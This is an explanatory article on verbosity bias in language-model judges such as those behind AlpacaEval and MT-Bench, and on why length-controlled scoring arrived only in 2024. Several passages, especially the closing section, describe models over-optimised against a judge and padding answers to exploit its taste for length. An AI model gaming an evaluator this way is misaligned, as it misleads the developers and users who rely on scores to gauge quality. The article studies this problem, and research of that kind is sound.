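# Verbosity bias in AI judges: the delay between its discovery in 2023 and length-controlled leaderboard scoring in 2024

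## How a judge's preferences become a leaderboard score

AlpacaEval is a public leaderboard, built by researchers at Stanford University, that ranks chatbots by having one language model grade the answers of the others. It grew out of an earlier project described in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which reported in May 2023 that model graders prefer longer answers. A month later, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named this tendency verbosity bias. AlpacaEval kept ranking models by a score that was not corrected for length until 12 March 2024, when its maintainers made a length-corrected score the default.

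### Why language models grade other language models

A simple program can check the answer to a question that has one right answer, but much of what people ask a chatbot has no single right answer. One of the AlpacaFarm test questions asks what toys would suit children's imaginative play. Older automatic metrics compare a reply with a small set of reference replies. ROUGE, for example, counts overlapping words, as Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) explains. Such a metric penalises a good list of toys for naming different toys from the reference. Zheng and colleagues judged comparison with reference replies ineffective for open-ended questions.

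People could compare the answers instead, but they are expensive. Dubois and colleagues, who built AlpacaFarm, hired 16 crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk at a median of $21 an hour to choose between pairs of answers. They put the cost at about $300 per 1,000 comparisons, or $242 to evaluate one model on their full question set, so evaluating ten versions of a model would cost $2,420.

The substitute for human annotators was a pool of 13 simulated ones, each a commercial language model with its own prompt. The pool cost $12 per 1,000 comparisons, or about $10 for a full evaluation. It matched the majority vote of three humans 65% of the time, and a fourth human matched that vote 66% of the time, so the cheap method looked about as good as one more crowd worker. But an agreement rate measures only how often two graders differ, not whether their differences all lean the same way.

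A judge is a language model that a researcher prompts to score answers or to choose the better of two. Some papers use "auto-annotator" or "evaluator" instead.

### How AlpacaEval computes a win rate

AlpacaEval replaced the pool of 13 with a single judge. The first version, AlpacaEval 1.0, used OpenAI's GPT-4 with one fixed prompt. According to the README of a 1.0 release, on PyPI's *AlpacaEval* page, 1,000 comparisons cost $13.60 and took 1,455 seconds, about 24 minutes. Crowd workers took roughly ten hours to make the same number.

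The test set holds 805 instructions from five existing collections. The AlpacaFarm team chose the mixture to resemble what visitors had typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an earlier Stanford chatbot, because privacy prevented them from releasing the visitors' own messages. Every model on the leaderboard faces the same opponent, a fixed model called the baseline, whose answers the project has already stored. In 1.0 the baseline was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The evaluation then runs as follows:

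1. The model under test answers all 805 instructions.
2. The program pairs each answer with the baseline's answer to the same instruction.
3. It puts the two answers in random order, because judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first.
4. The judge reads the instruction and both answers and picks the better one.
5. The program turns the verdict into a number for the model under test: 1 for a win, 0 for a loss, and one half if the two answers are identical.
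6. It averages the 805 numbers and multiplies by 100.

The result is the raw win rate. AlpacaEval 2.0, which came out on 3 January 2024, kept this procedure and changed the models. GPT-4 Turbo, then a newer and cheaper version of GPT-4, became both baseline and judge. Step 5 changed too, according to the later README that Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* page reproduces. The judge now outputs a single token, and the program reads off the probability the judge gave to each choice, so a narrow preference might count as 0.55 and a clear one as 0.95. In symbols, with p(x) for the judge's probability of preferring the model's answer on instruction x:

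raw win rate = 100 × average of p(x) over the 805 instructions

Here is a test with four instructions and invented numbers.

| Instruction | Judge's probability for the model | Win or loss only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Average × 100 | 65 | 75 |

The 2.0 method gives the model 65%. Counting only wins and losses, as 1.0 did, gives it 75%, because the weak preference on instruction 2 has the same weight as the strong one on instruction 1.

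A score means little unless the reader knows the baseline. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 65% into 35%. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on the 1.0 leaderboard and 23.6% on 2.0, which used a much stronger baseline and a different judge.

The leaderboard doesn't compare two models directly. The judge compares each model's answers with the baseline's, and the leaderboard ranks the models by their average scores. In the sample table of the 1.0 README, Guanaco-65B scores 71.8% and Vicuna-13B scores 70.4%. The gap of 1.4 points is smaller than the standard error of either score (1.6 points) and amounts to about eleven of 805 verdicts, so a slight bias in the judge could reverse their order.

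### Model grades and human votes

Two other evaluations come up constantly alongside AlpacaEval, and both come from Zheng's team. One relies on a judge and the other on people.

MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. A model might have to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each of the two replies out of ten, and the model's score is the average of its 160 grades. This method doesn't compare the replies with those of a baseline or any other model, but the score still depends on a language model's judgment.

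Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, is a website where people judge AI models. A visitor types a question of their own, sees replies from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one, after which the site reveals the models' names. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The gap between two models' ratings corresponds to an expected win rate. The site gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month.

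Developers cannot run thousands of live votes on every draft of a model, so they use judge-based benchmarks as cheap approximations to the Arena. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) treats the Arena as a "silver standard" rather than a gold one because internet users may also reward surface features over things that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy. Human votes measure something different from a judge's verdicts, but they also reflect some preference for length.

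To compare a leaderboard with the Arena, researchers mostly use the Spearman correlation, which looks only at the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps. It equals 1 when two rankings are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For n models without ties, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

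If two rankings of four models differ only by one swapped pair of neighbours, the squared rank differences sum to 2 and the correlation is 0.8. With more models, a single swap barely lowers the correlation. The raw AlpacaEval 2.0 ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the Arena over 38 shared models, which by the same formula means a typical (root-mean-square) disagreement of nearly four places per model. Much of a high correlation comes from telling strong models from weak ones, which is easy, so the correlation can stay high even when a bias reorders models of similar quality.

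### How a taste for length enters the average

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. Model A's answer gives seven minutes for a soft yolk and ten for a firm one. Model B's answer contains the same advice, but it opens with a remark about how easy boiled eggs are, gives each time in a full sentence, and repeats both times in a summary.

A judge that looked only at content would give both replies the same probability of beating the baseline's answer, say 0.50. A judge with a taste for length might give A 0.50 and B 0.60. On one question this is trivial. But if B pads every answer and the judge reacts the same way each time, B's raw win rate goes up by ten points. Now let A be the better model, one that would score 55% on content alone against B's 50%. If A's answers are about as long as the baseline's, A stays at 55% while B climbs to 60%, and the leaderboard shows them in the wrong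 order. (These numbers too are invented.)

Adding more questions would not remove a judge's preference for longer answers. Averaging over 805 instructions cancels random mistakes, because some favour the model and some count against it, but it does not cancel a consistent bias. Randomising the order of the answers does not solve the problem either. If the program shows the baseline first half the time, a judge's preference for the first answer averages out, but length is part of the answer itself and cannot be shuffled. Dubois and colleagues confirm that the original design randomised the order and had no control for length or style.

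AlpacaEval also allowed longer answers than AlpacaFarm had. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, most models could write at most 300 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 for short replies to keep them comparable. AlpacaEval raised the limit to 2,000 tokens and used new baseline answers generated without a length limit. ChatGPT won 61.4% of its simulated comparisons when asked for short replies. Without that request, it won 89% on AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues report in the AlpacaFarm paper. The judge and the baseline's answers had also changed, so the increase can't be attributed to length alone.

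Some of the credit that longer answers receive is deserved, because they are often longer as a result of containing more. The AlpacaFarm paper shows two replies to a question about the five most common causes of stress. The first, from a model before training on preference data, names five causes in a single sentence. The second, from after that training, is a numbered list with a line of explanation for each cause, such as deadlines and workload under work, and debt under money. A reader who picks the second reply may want the explanations and not care about the word count.

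Zheng and colleagues define verbosity bias as favouring a longer answer even though it is no clearer, better or more accurate than a shorter one, so a judge that usually picks the longer answer is not necessarily biased. To isolate the bias, they needed pairs of answers that differed in length but not in content. They took answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the items without adding information, and placed the reworded list in front of the original. The new answer has twice as many items, but a judge has no good reason to prefer it.

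Ordinary leaderboard data doesn't have pairs of answers that differ only in length. In the AlpacaEval team's own data, a rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the human majority 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single human. This could be because people share the bias or because the longer answers were better. Anyone who wants to correct the score therefore has to decide how much of the judge's preference for long answers to remove.

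### Four events that can look like one

"When did AlpacaEval deal with its length bias?" has several possible answers, because four different things happened at different times.

- Researchers measured the bias. They ran a test, such as the repeated list, and published a result. A measurement of this kind leaves every leaderboard exactly as it was.
- The maintainers acknowledged it on the leaderboard. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, in wording from the period when text-davinci-003 was still the baseline, carries a caution that GPT-4 and Claude may favour longer outputs. It has a column for length beside the win rate, and its section on limitations calls it unclear whether wordier answers are any more useful. A careful reader could mentally mark down a long-winded model, but the warning moved no model up or down.
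- Somebody proposed a correction. A proposal supplies a formula that anyone can apply to the stored verdicts to get an alternative ranking. Members of the community put forward several in early 2024, while the official table stayed the same.
- The maintainers corrected the default score. From 12 March 2024, the date in the update log that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the leaderboard used the length-controlled win rate, an estimate from a fitted regression of what a model would score if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

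The last change changed which number people see first and quote, and therefore which one developers have a reason to raise. The website and the software still display the raw win rate.

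## Who reported the bias in 2023, and what they measured

The AlpacaFarm team at Stanford published the first of these measurements in May 2023. By October, four other research groups had published their own, and the Stanford team had added a second set of figures to AlpacaEval's documentation. All of them found some bias towards longer answers, but its measured strength depended heavily on the test. GPT-4 rarely preferred padded answers in one experiment, but in another it chose the much longer answer nearly every time.

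### People and simulated judges lean the same way

In an appendix on their annotators, Dubois and colleagues reported that crowd workers picked the longer of two outputs 62% of the time and simulated judges 64%. If length were unrelated to quality and taste, both figures would be near 50%. The team wanted judges that imitate people, so a shared preference for longer outputs counted in the simulation's favour.

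The 64% is an average across all 13 judges, of which five ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on text-davinci-003. To vary the judges' preferences, the team told one GPT-4 judge to prefer long outputs and another to prefer short ones. These two instructions may roughly cancel out, but they make the average a poor guide to how GPT-4 judges without instructions about length.

The models that the team trained on these preferences also produced longer answers. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters. In a method called best-of-16, the model generates sixteen answers, and a scoring model trained to predict annotators' preferences selects one. The selected answers averaged 570 characters. In the parallel experiment with human preferences, the best-of-16 answers were about as long, and the win rate among human annotators rose from 44% to 51%.

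The longer answers were not necessarily better. When asked who made Berlin, the starting model replied in one sentence that the German people did. A model trained on human preferences wrote a paragraph of history that called Otto von Bismarck the city's mayor, and one trained on simulated preferences wrote that the Romans conquered Berlin and renamed it. Dubois and colleagues acknowledged such invented facts and said it was unclear whether the training had improved faithfulness or knowledge.

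They also thought length probably explained an odd result in their human evaluation. A small model trained with reinforcement learning won 55.1% of its comparisons with the baseline, while ChatGPT, which they had asked for short replies, won 52.9%. The gap is small enough to be chance, since each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points.

Both the simulated judges and the human annotators still rejected long answers when the quality was bad enough. LLaMA 7B, a language model not yet trained to follow instructions, wrote the longest answers in the experiment, averaging 950 characters. The simulated judges preferred its answers in 11% of comparisons, and the human annotators did in 7%.

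The team kept revising the paper after May. The latest version cites the MT-Bench paper, which came out in June, so any given figure in the latest version may date from after the first.

### A list that repeats itself

The AlpacaFarm percentages come from ordinary pairs of answers. Zheng and colleagues instead padded 23 MT-Bench answers with reworded versions of their own lists, which they called the "repetitive list" attack. A judge failed if it rated the padded answer above the original, and a tie counted as a pass.

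Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). As a check, Zheng's team also gave the judges pairs of identical answers, which they always rated as ties. The two weaker judges could therefore recognise a tie when nothing had changed, but the extra text led them to prefer the longer answers.

Twenty-three answers are enough to show that GPT-4 fails less often than the other two, but too few to estimate its failure rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 28% for GPT-4 and about 72% to 99% for each of the others.

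The test also covers only one, rather conspicuous kind of padding, in which the last five of ten list items repeat the first five. A judge that passes can detect repetition, but it might still reward an unnecessary introduction or a third example where two would do. The pass-or-fail result can also hide a slight bias toward length, because a judge still passes if that bias leads it to call a tie when it would otherwise rate the padded answer slightly worse.

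### AlpacaEval's table of judges

AlpacaEval's developers went back to ordinary pairs. They had about 650 instructions for which four crowd workers had each compared two answers, and they ran a range of candidate judges on the same material. For pairs whose answers differed by more than 30 characters, they worked out how often each judge preferred the longer one. These are some of the results in the README that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, with each judge's rate of agreement with the human majority beside them:

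| Judge | Prefers the longer answer | Agrees with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompt from LMSYS (Zheng's group) | 74% | 65.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | 70% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4, AlpacaEval's prompt | 68% | 69.2% |
| Claude | 66% | 65.3% |
| Individual crowd workers | 64% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4, AlpacaFarm's prompt | 60% | 66.4% |
| ChatGPT | 59% | 57.3% |

GPT-4 appears three times, at 60%, 68% and 74%. The setups differ in more than wording, because some judges see worked examples or several comparisons at once. Still, the spread is wide enough that no single number describes GPT-4's length preference, which depends on the prompt as well as the model.

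A low percentage isn't necessarily a good sign either. ChatGPT has the lowest in the table and also by far the worst agreement with people. The README lists a high variance for it, meaning it often gave a different verdict when it judged the same pair again. A judge that chose at random would pick the longer answer 50% of the time, so random error pulls the figure down towards 50% and can hide a preference for longer answers.

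The team advised users to pick a judge that scored below about 70%, and it listed the LMSYS judge only for reference. AlpacaEval's own judge met that standard. Its figure was only modestly higher than the crowd workers' 64%, with a gap of four points and, because there were so few instructions, a sampling error of roughly two points on each figure. The crowd workers' figure may itself be biased, according to the README.

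The Ecosyste.ms copy dates from after 2023, and its table includes later additions. One is a judge built on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a 2024 model. That judge preferred the longer answer 79% of the time.

### From single verdicts to the final score

A bias of a few points in individual verdicts could still have a large effect on a leaderboard if some models write much more than others. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) came across such an effect in June while comparing training datasets for *How Far Can Camels Go?* They trained separate copies of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a dozen public datasets and on mixtures of them. GPT-4 then compared each copy's answers with those of text-davinci-003 on the 805 AlpacaFarm instructions, with an output limit of 2,048 tokens.

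The win rates closely followed the average number of unique tokens in a copy's answers, counting repeated tokens only once. The Pearson correlation was 0.96, where 1 means that all points lie on an upward-sloping straight line. The token count therefore accounts statistically for about 92% of the variation in win rate among these models.

The copy trained on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that users shared online, won 70.5% of its comparisons, while a copy trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning won 6.0%. Replies in the ShareGPT data are on average nearly seven times as long as those in the reasoning data. On a set of school mathematics problems, however, the reasoning copy scored 39.5 and the ShareGPT copy 16.0.

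GPT-4 was probably not just rewarding text that resembled its own, though much of the long training data came from OpenAI's models. People wrote both the Open Assistant and Dolly datasets. Open Assistant's replies are more than twice as long as Dolly's, and the model trained on them won 58.1%, compared with 13.7% for the model trained on Dolly.

Wang's team doubted that GPT-4 was merely counting tokens, because it did so well on other tasks. The datasets differ in many ways besides length, and a model that has learned to give curt replies may be a worse assistant for open-ended requests. A correlation across about a dozen models can't separate these possibilities, but it does show that a developer who looked only at the win rate would have had trouble telling whether a model was more capable or just wrote longer replies.

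The team also asked 18 researchers and students to rate answers to 332 instructions. Their preferences mostly agreed with GPT-4's, but differed on one pair of models. GPT-4 ranked a 7-billion-parameter model trained partly on chatbot output (48.6% win rate) above a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data (43.4%), while the human raters found the larger model's answers acceptable more often. An acceptable answer had to fulfil the request without repetition or significant errors.

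The paper included the claim about length before it used the name AlpacaEval for its evaluation. An earlier version, which still credits AlpacaFarm, mentions a suspected "strong bias toward long, diverse generations by GPT-4".

### Long answers with errors against short answers without

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, July 2023) tested how far a judge would favor length over accuracy. The researchers had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 general questions, covering six kinds of answer in versions of about 100 and 50 words. One kind was correct, and three others contained one minor factual error, several minor ones or several major ones. The remaining two imitated learners of English, with spelling or grammar mistakes. When GPT-4 left out the required mistakes, the researchers edited the answers by hand.

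To a question about how to deal with stress, the answer with minor errors recommends sleeping for ten hours and meditating with guidance from an invented professional. The answer with major errors recommends drinking ten cups of coffee a day.

Every kind of answer met every other kind on every question, in both orders, which makes 5,280 comparisons. Crowd workers, GPT-4 and Claude-1 judged all of them, and 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into an Elo rating for each kind of answer:

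| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Several minor errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

GPT-4, Claude-1 and the crowd workers all rated the 100-word answers with several minor errors above the 50-word answers with none, while the experts rated the two about equally. The crowd workers also rated the long answers with major errors above the short correct ones. GPT-4 did not do this overall, but Wu and Aji found individual cases in which it identified major errors and still chose the longer answer.

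With a win counted as 1 and a tie as one half, the Elo formula is

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

GPT-4's ratings put the long version of a correct answer 386 points above the short one, so the formula gives the long version an expected score of about 0.90. The expected score is 0.82 for Claude-1's ratings, 0.68 for the experts' and 0.67 for the crowd workers'.

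Wu and Aji concluded that GPT-4 had the strongest bias towards length and the experts the weakest, but the ratings make this less clear. Crowd workers declared many ties, and all their ratings were within 170 points of one another, while GPT-4's were spread over 900. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 43% of the judge's full range with GPT-4, 41% with Claude-1, 40% with the experts and 71% with the crowd workers. GPT-4 took more points off short answers because it separated all the answers more sharply. The crowd workers seem to have cared the most about length relative to the other faults in the experiment.

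It is hard to tell how much of this is bias. The prompt told the judges to consider the level of detail along with helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, and Wu and Aji accept that this made a preference for longer text likely. A 50-word answer also usually contains less information than a 100-word one, so the judges may have been rewarding content. Neither reason justifies rating flawed long answers above correct short ones, unless extra advice matters more than avoiding an invented expert or a wrong number. Wu and Aji suggested having judges rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Doing so made GPT-4 noticeably better at penalising factual errors, but not the crowd workers.

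### What a preference for length proves

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, by Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, appeared in October 2023 and dealt with this problem directly. Saito's team thought the list test was too narrow because it covered only answers in the form of lists. They cite its results, with GPT-4 below 10% and the other judges above 90%, so these were public by October at the latest, regardless of any later revisions to the paper by Zheng's team.

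In their first experiment, Saito and colleagues used three writing tasks: a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, an email to a professor and a comparison of smartphones. They generated 100 answers to each with one small model, Vicuna-7B, and had GPT-4 compare pairs of them in both orders. If its choice changed with the order, they counted a draw. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in word count was large enough.

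They declined to call this a bias because the longer blog posts might have been better. They could not check this, because nobody knew the right verdict on each pair.

The reason is easy to see in symbols. Let q be the fraction of pairs in which the longer answer really is better. Let a be how often the judge is right about those pairs, and b how often it is right when the shorter answer is better. Then

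share of verdicts for the longer answer = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

If the longer answer is better in 75% of pairs, a judge that is right 80% of the time regardless of length chooses the longer answer in 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of pairs, with no length bias. A badly biased judge can produce the same figure. If the longer answer is better in half of pairs, and the judge is right 80% of the time in those pairs but only 50% of the time in the rest, it also chooses the longer answer in 65% of pairs. AlpacaFarm's 64% and AlpacaEval's 68% are likewise shares of pairs in which the longer answer was chosen, so they could come from either kind of judge.

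Saito's team used human choices in place of the unknown right verdict. They were interested in judges that replace people in producing training data. Such a judge only has to choose as people would, even if people also favor longer answers. They considered a judge fair if it agreed with the human choice equally often whether the person preferred the longer or the shorter answer.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both showed a bias towards longer text on HH-RLHF, a public collection of paired conversations in which a person has marked the more helpful of the two. The judges usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer conversation, but often picked the longer one even when people had chosen the shorter. On the authors' measure, which is zero for a judge that treats both cases alike, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. One explanation the authors considered is that the models had learned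 this preference from human data, since people in this collection also tended to favour the longer text.

This is better evidence than a bare percentage, but the collection has only one human verdict per pair, and individual verdicts are often wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that the longer answer is truly better in 70% of pairs, that people judge correctly 75% of the time regardless of length, and that the judge is never wrong. People will then choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs. The judge will agree with 88% of those choices but with only 56% of their choices of the shorter answer, because a larger share of those are mistakes. A perfect judge would therefore show a 31-point gap in agreement.

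So GPT-4's score could in principle come largely from noise in the human data. GPT-3.5's score is harder to explain this way, because such noise produces a smaller gap for a less accurate judge, and GPT-3.5, the weaker model, had the larger gap.

Saito and colleagues also reported that the strength of the preference varied between their three tasks, which would make it hard to adjust scores afterwards without knowing the pattern for each prompt. The preference may even reverse, and they cite 2023 work by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 gave shorter summaries higher marks for faithfulness and coverage when it graded them one at a time.

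### How GPT-4 could resist padding and still favour length

The list test and AlpacaEval's table cover three of the same model families, and they put them in a different order.

| Judge | Prefers the padded list (Zheng and colleagues) | Prefers the longer ordinary answer (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 / ChatGPT | 91.3% | 59% |
| Claude | 91.3% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 8.7% | 60% to 74%, depending on the setup |

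The two teams used different prompts and may have used different versions of the models, so small differences between the columns mean little. But the difference is not small for ChatGPT, which was one of the two worst judges on the padded lists and has the weakest preference for length in AlpacaEval's table.

The columns measure different things. If a judge prefers the padded list, the added words caused the preference, but the result may hold only for that kind of padding. A count over ordinary answers covers the kinds of length that models actually produce, but it can't separate the judge's preference for length from the real merits of the longer answers.

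GPT-4's two results are compatible if it favors detail. Repeating a list in different words adds no detail, so it earns no extra credit, and a capable judge will detect the repetition. Wang's correlation with the number of unique tokens suggests the same thing, because a slightly reworded list adds few of them. Ordinary long answers add new words and usually new points. GPT-4 may give credit for each point whether or not the person who asked needed it, and in Wu and Aji's experiment it often did so even when some of the points were false.

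GPT-3.5 probably failed the list test because it didn't detect the repetition or didn't penalize it. Two ordinary answers to the same question differ in many ways, and a judge that often gives different verdicts on the same pair will divide its choices more evenly between long and short answers. GPT-3.5's 59% therefore reflects its inconsistency more than a weaker preference for long answers.

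## Why the first responses left the score unchanged

By the end of June 2023, two research groups were publishing chatbot rankings based on GPT-4's judgments, and both had reported that language-model judges favor longer answers. Neither group corrected its score for length that year. Zheng's group had remedies for other faults in its judge but not for this bias. The Stanford group had found the same preference in people and took that as a reason not to correct for length.

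### A remedy for answer order but not for length

The MT-Bench paper's section on remedies deals mainly with two problems, one of which is that GPT-4 often changed its verdict when two answers swapped places. On pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. Zheng and colleagues therefore asked the judge twice, once in each order, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. Adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt raised consistency to 77.5%, but it also made each call four times as expensive, and the team kept the plain prompt as its default.

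The other problem was grading mathematics. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 3 when it first solved the problem separately and then graded with its own solution as a reference.

The section offers no remedy for verbosity bias. The effect of answer order is much easier to remove, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a judge gives one of two equally good answers a probability of 0.60 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. The average is 0.50, which is correct. Now suppose the same answer is also longer, and the judge adds 0.10 for that. The probabilities become 0.70 and 0.50, which average 0.60. Averaging over both orders still removes the effect of order, but the 0.10 added for length remains.

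To cancel the effect of length in the same way, Zheng's team would have needed a second version of every answer, with the same content at a different length. They had made such versions of the 23 answers in their repeated-list test, but only by adding plainly redundant text. Cutting an ordinary 300-word answer to 150 words usually removes something a reader might want. The team had the same difficulty when testing whether judges prefer their own answers. They could not easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, so they left the question open.

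The list test in "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" may also have made a remedy seem less urgent, because GPT-4, the intended judge, failed on only 2 of the 23 answers. The paper's introduction describes some of the biases as minor or possible to mitigate.

The team's one attempt to control length was an instruction in their default prompt for comparing two answers, which told the judge not to let length influence its evaluation. The same prompt also told the judge to consider depth and level of detail, which longer answers tend to have more of. The length instruction probably did little for weaker judges. If the team used this prompt for the list test, as seems likely, GPT-3.5 and Claude nearly always preferred the padded answer despite being told to ignore length.

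The MT-Bench score comes from grading one answer at a time, not from that prompt. The default prompt for single-answer grading says nothing about length, though it lists level of detail among the criteria. Order bias, which the team knew how to fix, cannot arise when the judge sees only one answer, but the published score had no protection against verbosity bias, which the team did not know how to fix.

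LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) announced on 22 June that the MT-Bench score would appear on the group's public leaderboard, alongside the Elo rating from 42,000 human votes and the result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Showing several scores partly addressed the judge's faults. Zheng's team had trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 selected conversations, and its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, almost matching the 6.00 of a model trained on the full set. Its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3, while the fully trained model reached 47.1. The team concluded that a small dataset can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers, and that no single benchmark can settle how good a model is. A reader who compared the columns could spot such a model, but its MT-Bench ranking still used the uncorrected grade.

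### Copying people, faults included

The AlpacaFarm team had a reason to leave length alone. AlpacaFarm was a simulator that let researchers try out training methods on cheap artificial feedback before paying for human feedback. A good simulator reproduces people's mistakes, so Dubois and colleagues welcomed the finding that the simulated judges, like people, preferred longer outputs. They took the same view of outputs with lists, which people preferred 69% of the time and the simulated judges 63%. From these figures they concluded that training in the simulator would push models toward similar preferences as training on human feedback, and that the resulting models would probably behave alike.

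The team reversed a random quarter of the simulated verdicts used for training, to reproduce the inconsistency of crowd workers. When people judged a model trained on these noisy verdicts, it won 43% of its comparisons, down slightly from 44% before that training. A model trained on the verdicts of one consistent GPT-4 judge won 50%. In the paper, the team accepts worse models as the trade-off for a more faithful simulator.

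Unlike the earlier simulation, AlpacaEval was meant to rank finished models, and inconsistent verdicts don't help with that. Its README, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, explains that the default judges leave out such variation because it may be undesirable in an evaluation. The team still kept the judges' bias toward longer answers because it had found similar biases in people, according to Dubois and colleagues' 2024 paper on length control.

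### The argument from human preferences

That reason takes up half a sentence in the 2024 paper. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The judge stands in for people, so the right score is the one that people would have produced.
2. The crowd workers' choices show what people want.
3. The judge and the crowd workers favour longer answers to about the same degree.
4. They will continue to do so once developers start trying to raise the score.

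If all four are true, removing the judge's preference for length would move the score away from human judgment.

The best-supported claim is that people and model judges prefer longer answers to about the same degree. In AlpacaFarm, people chose the longer answer 62% of the time and simulated judges 64%. In AlpacaEval, the figures were 64% and 68%. But two judges can choose the longer answer equally often without choosing it in the same cases. People might choose long answers to history questions and short ones to coding questions, while a model did the reverse, and the overall percentages could still match.

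The more important test is how well length alone predicts the crowd workers' preferences. AlpacaEval's table of judges includes a rule that always picks the longer answer. This rule agreed with the human majority 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single crowd worker and 57.3% for ChatGPT. Random choice would give 50%, so the rule gets more than three quarters of the way from chance to a single crowd worker's agreement rate.

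This is a problem for anyone who validates a judge by its agreement with people, because on these data a judge could get most of that agreement by counting characters. The same weakness affects a stronger-looking result from Zheng's team, who found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time when neither declared a tie, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. High agreement with people cannot reveal a bias that the people share. Agreement was also only about 70% for closely matched models and nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so it was lowest where a slight preference for length could change the ranking.

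The always-longest rule does much worse at ranking whole models. Across the nine models compared in the README, its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.27 with the human ranking, or a typical error of about three places. AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge reached 0.97. The README warns that nine models are too few for a reliable correlation, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance, so neither the crowd workers nor GPT-4 simply ranked models by length.

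The two results are compatible. Among ordinary answers, the longer one often wins, so a rule that picks the longer answer does well on individual pairs. But the same rule would rank a rambling model near the top, however poor its answers were. The nine-model test therefore shows that GPT-4 doesn't only count words, but length could still affect how it ranks two competent models when one is brief and the other wordy.

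### Doubts about the crowd workers

The maintainers did not fully trust their own human data. In their README, they took the success of the always-longest rule as a sign that the annotators had a strong bias. They suggested that the preference for length came from how they collected the annotations and was perhaps not a true human preference. They also reported that the crowd workers tended to favour style, including length and lists, over factual accuracy, and that 16 workers could not represent everybody.

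The working conditions make this plausible. The AlpacaFarm team paid workers $0.25 for each pair, and according to the README the median worker spent about 37 seconds on one. In that time, they had to read an instruction and two answers and choose between them. Checking a doubtful claim would take longer than the whole task. The team asked workers to consider whether an answer was helpful, natural and accurate, and then to follow their own taste. The guidelines included a warning about repetition but nothing about length.

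The human data were not entirely independent of GPT-4 either. The team compared each worker's choices with GPT-4's, found one worker who agreed with it only about half the time, stopped working with that person and deleted their annotations. This was a sensible way to catch somebody who was clicking at random, since all the other workers agreed with GPT-4 much more often. But agreement with GPT-4 had then helped decide whose annotations to keep, and the team later used the same data to check GPT-4 against people.

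If the crowd workers preferred long answers because they were in a hurry, the argument from human preferences fails, because the judge would be copying a flaw in how the data was collected. The maintainers made this point in their documentation and still left the score uncorrected, so they can't have considered the match with human preferences a complete justification. They may have treated it more as a reason not to rush a correction.

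### What happens when developers aim for the score

The last premise, that the match would survive attempts to raise the score, was the weakest. A feature such as length can predict human preferences well as long as nobody exploits it. Once developers learn that length raises the score, they can lengthen their models' answers without improving the content, and length stops being a useful sign of quality. Dubois and colleagues make this point in the 2024 paper and add that AI systems could exploit AlpacaEval's biases in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

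The team had some evidence of such a divergence as early as 2023. In one AlpacaFarm experiment, Dubois and colleagues trained a scoring model on annotators' verdicts and then optimised language models more and more strongly for its scores. When people supplied the verdicts, the win rate rose and then fell because the models had begun to exploit errors in the scoring model, a problem researchers call over-optimisation. The pool of 13 simulated judges, with added noise, produced the same rise and fall. With a single GPT-4 judge, the win rate kept rising, so a developer who trusted it would have continued optimising well after human ratings had started to fall.

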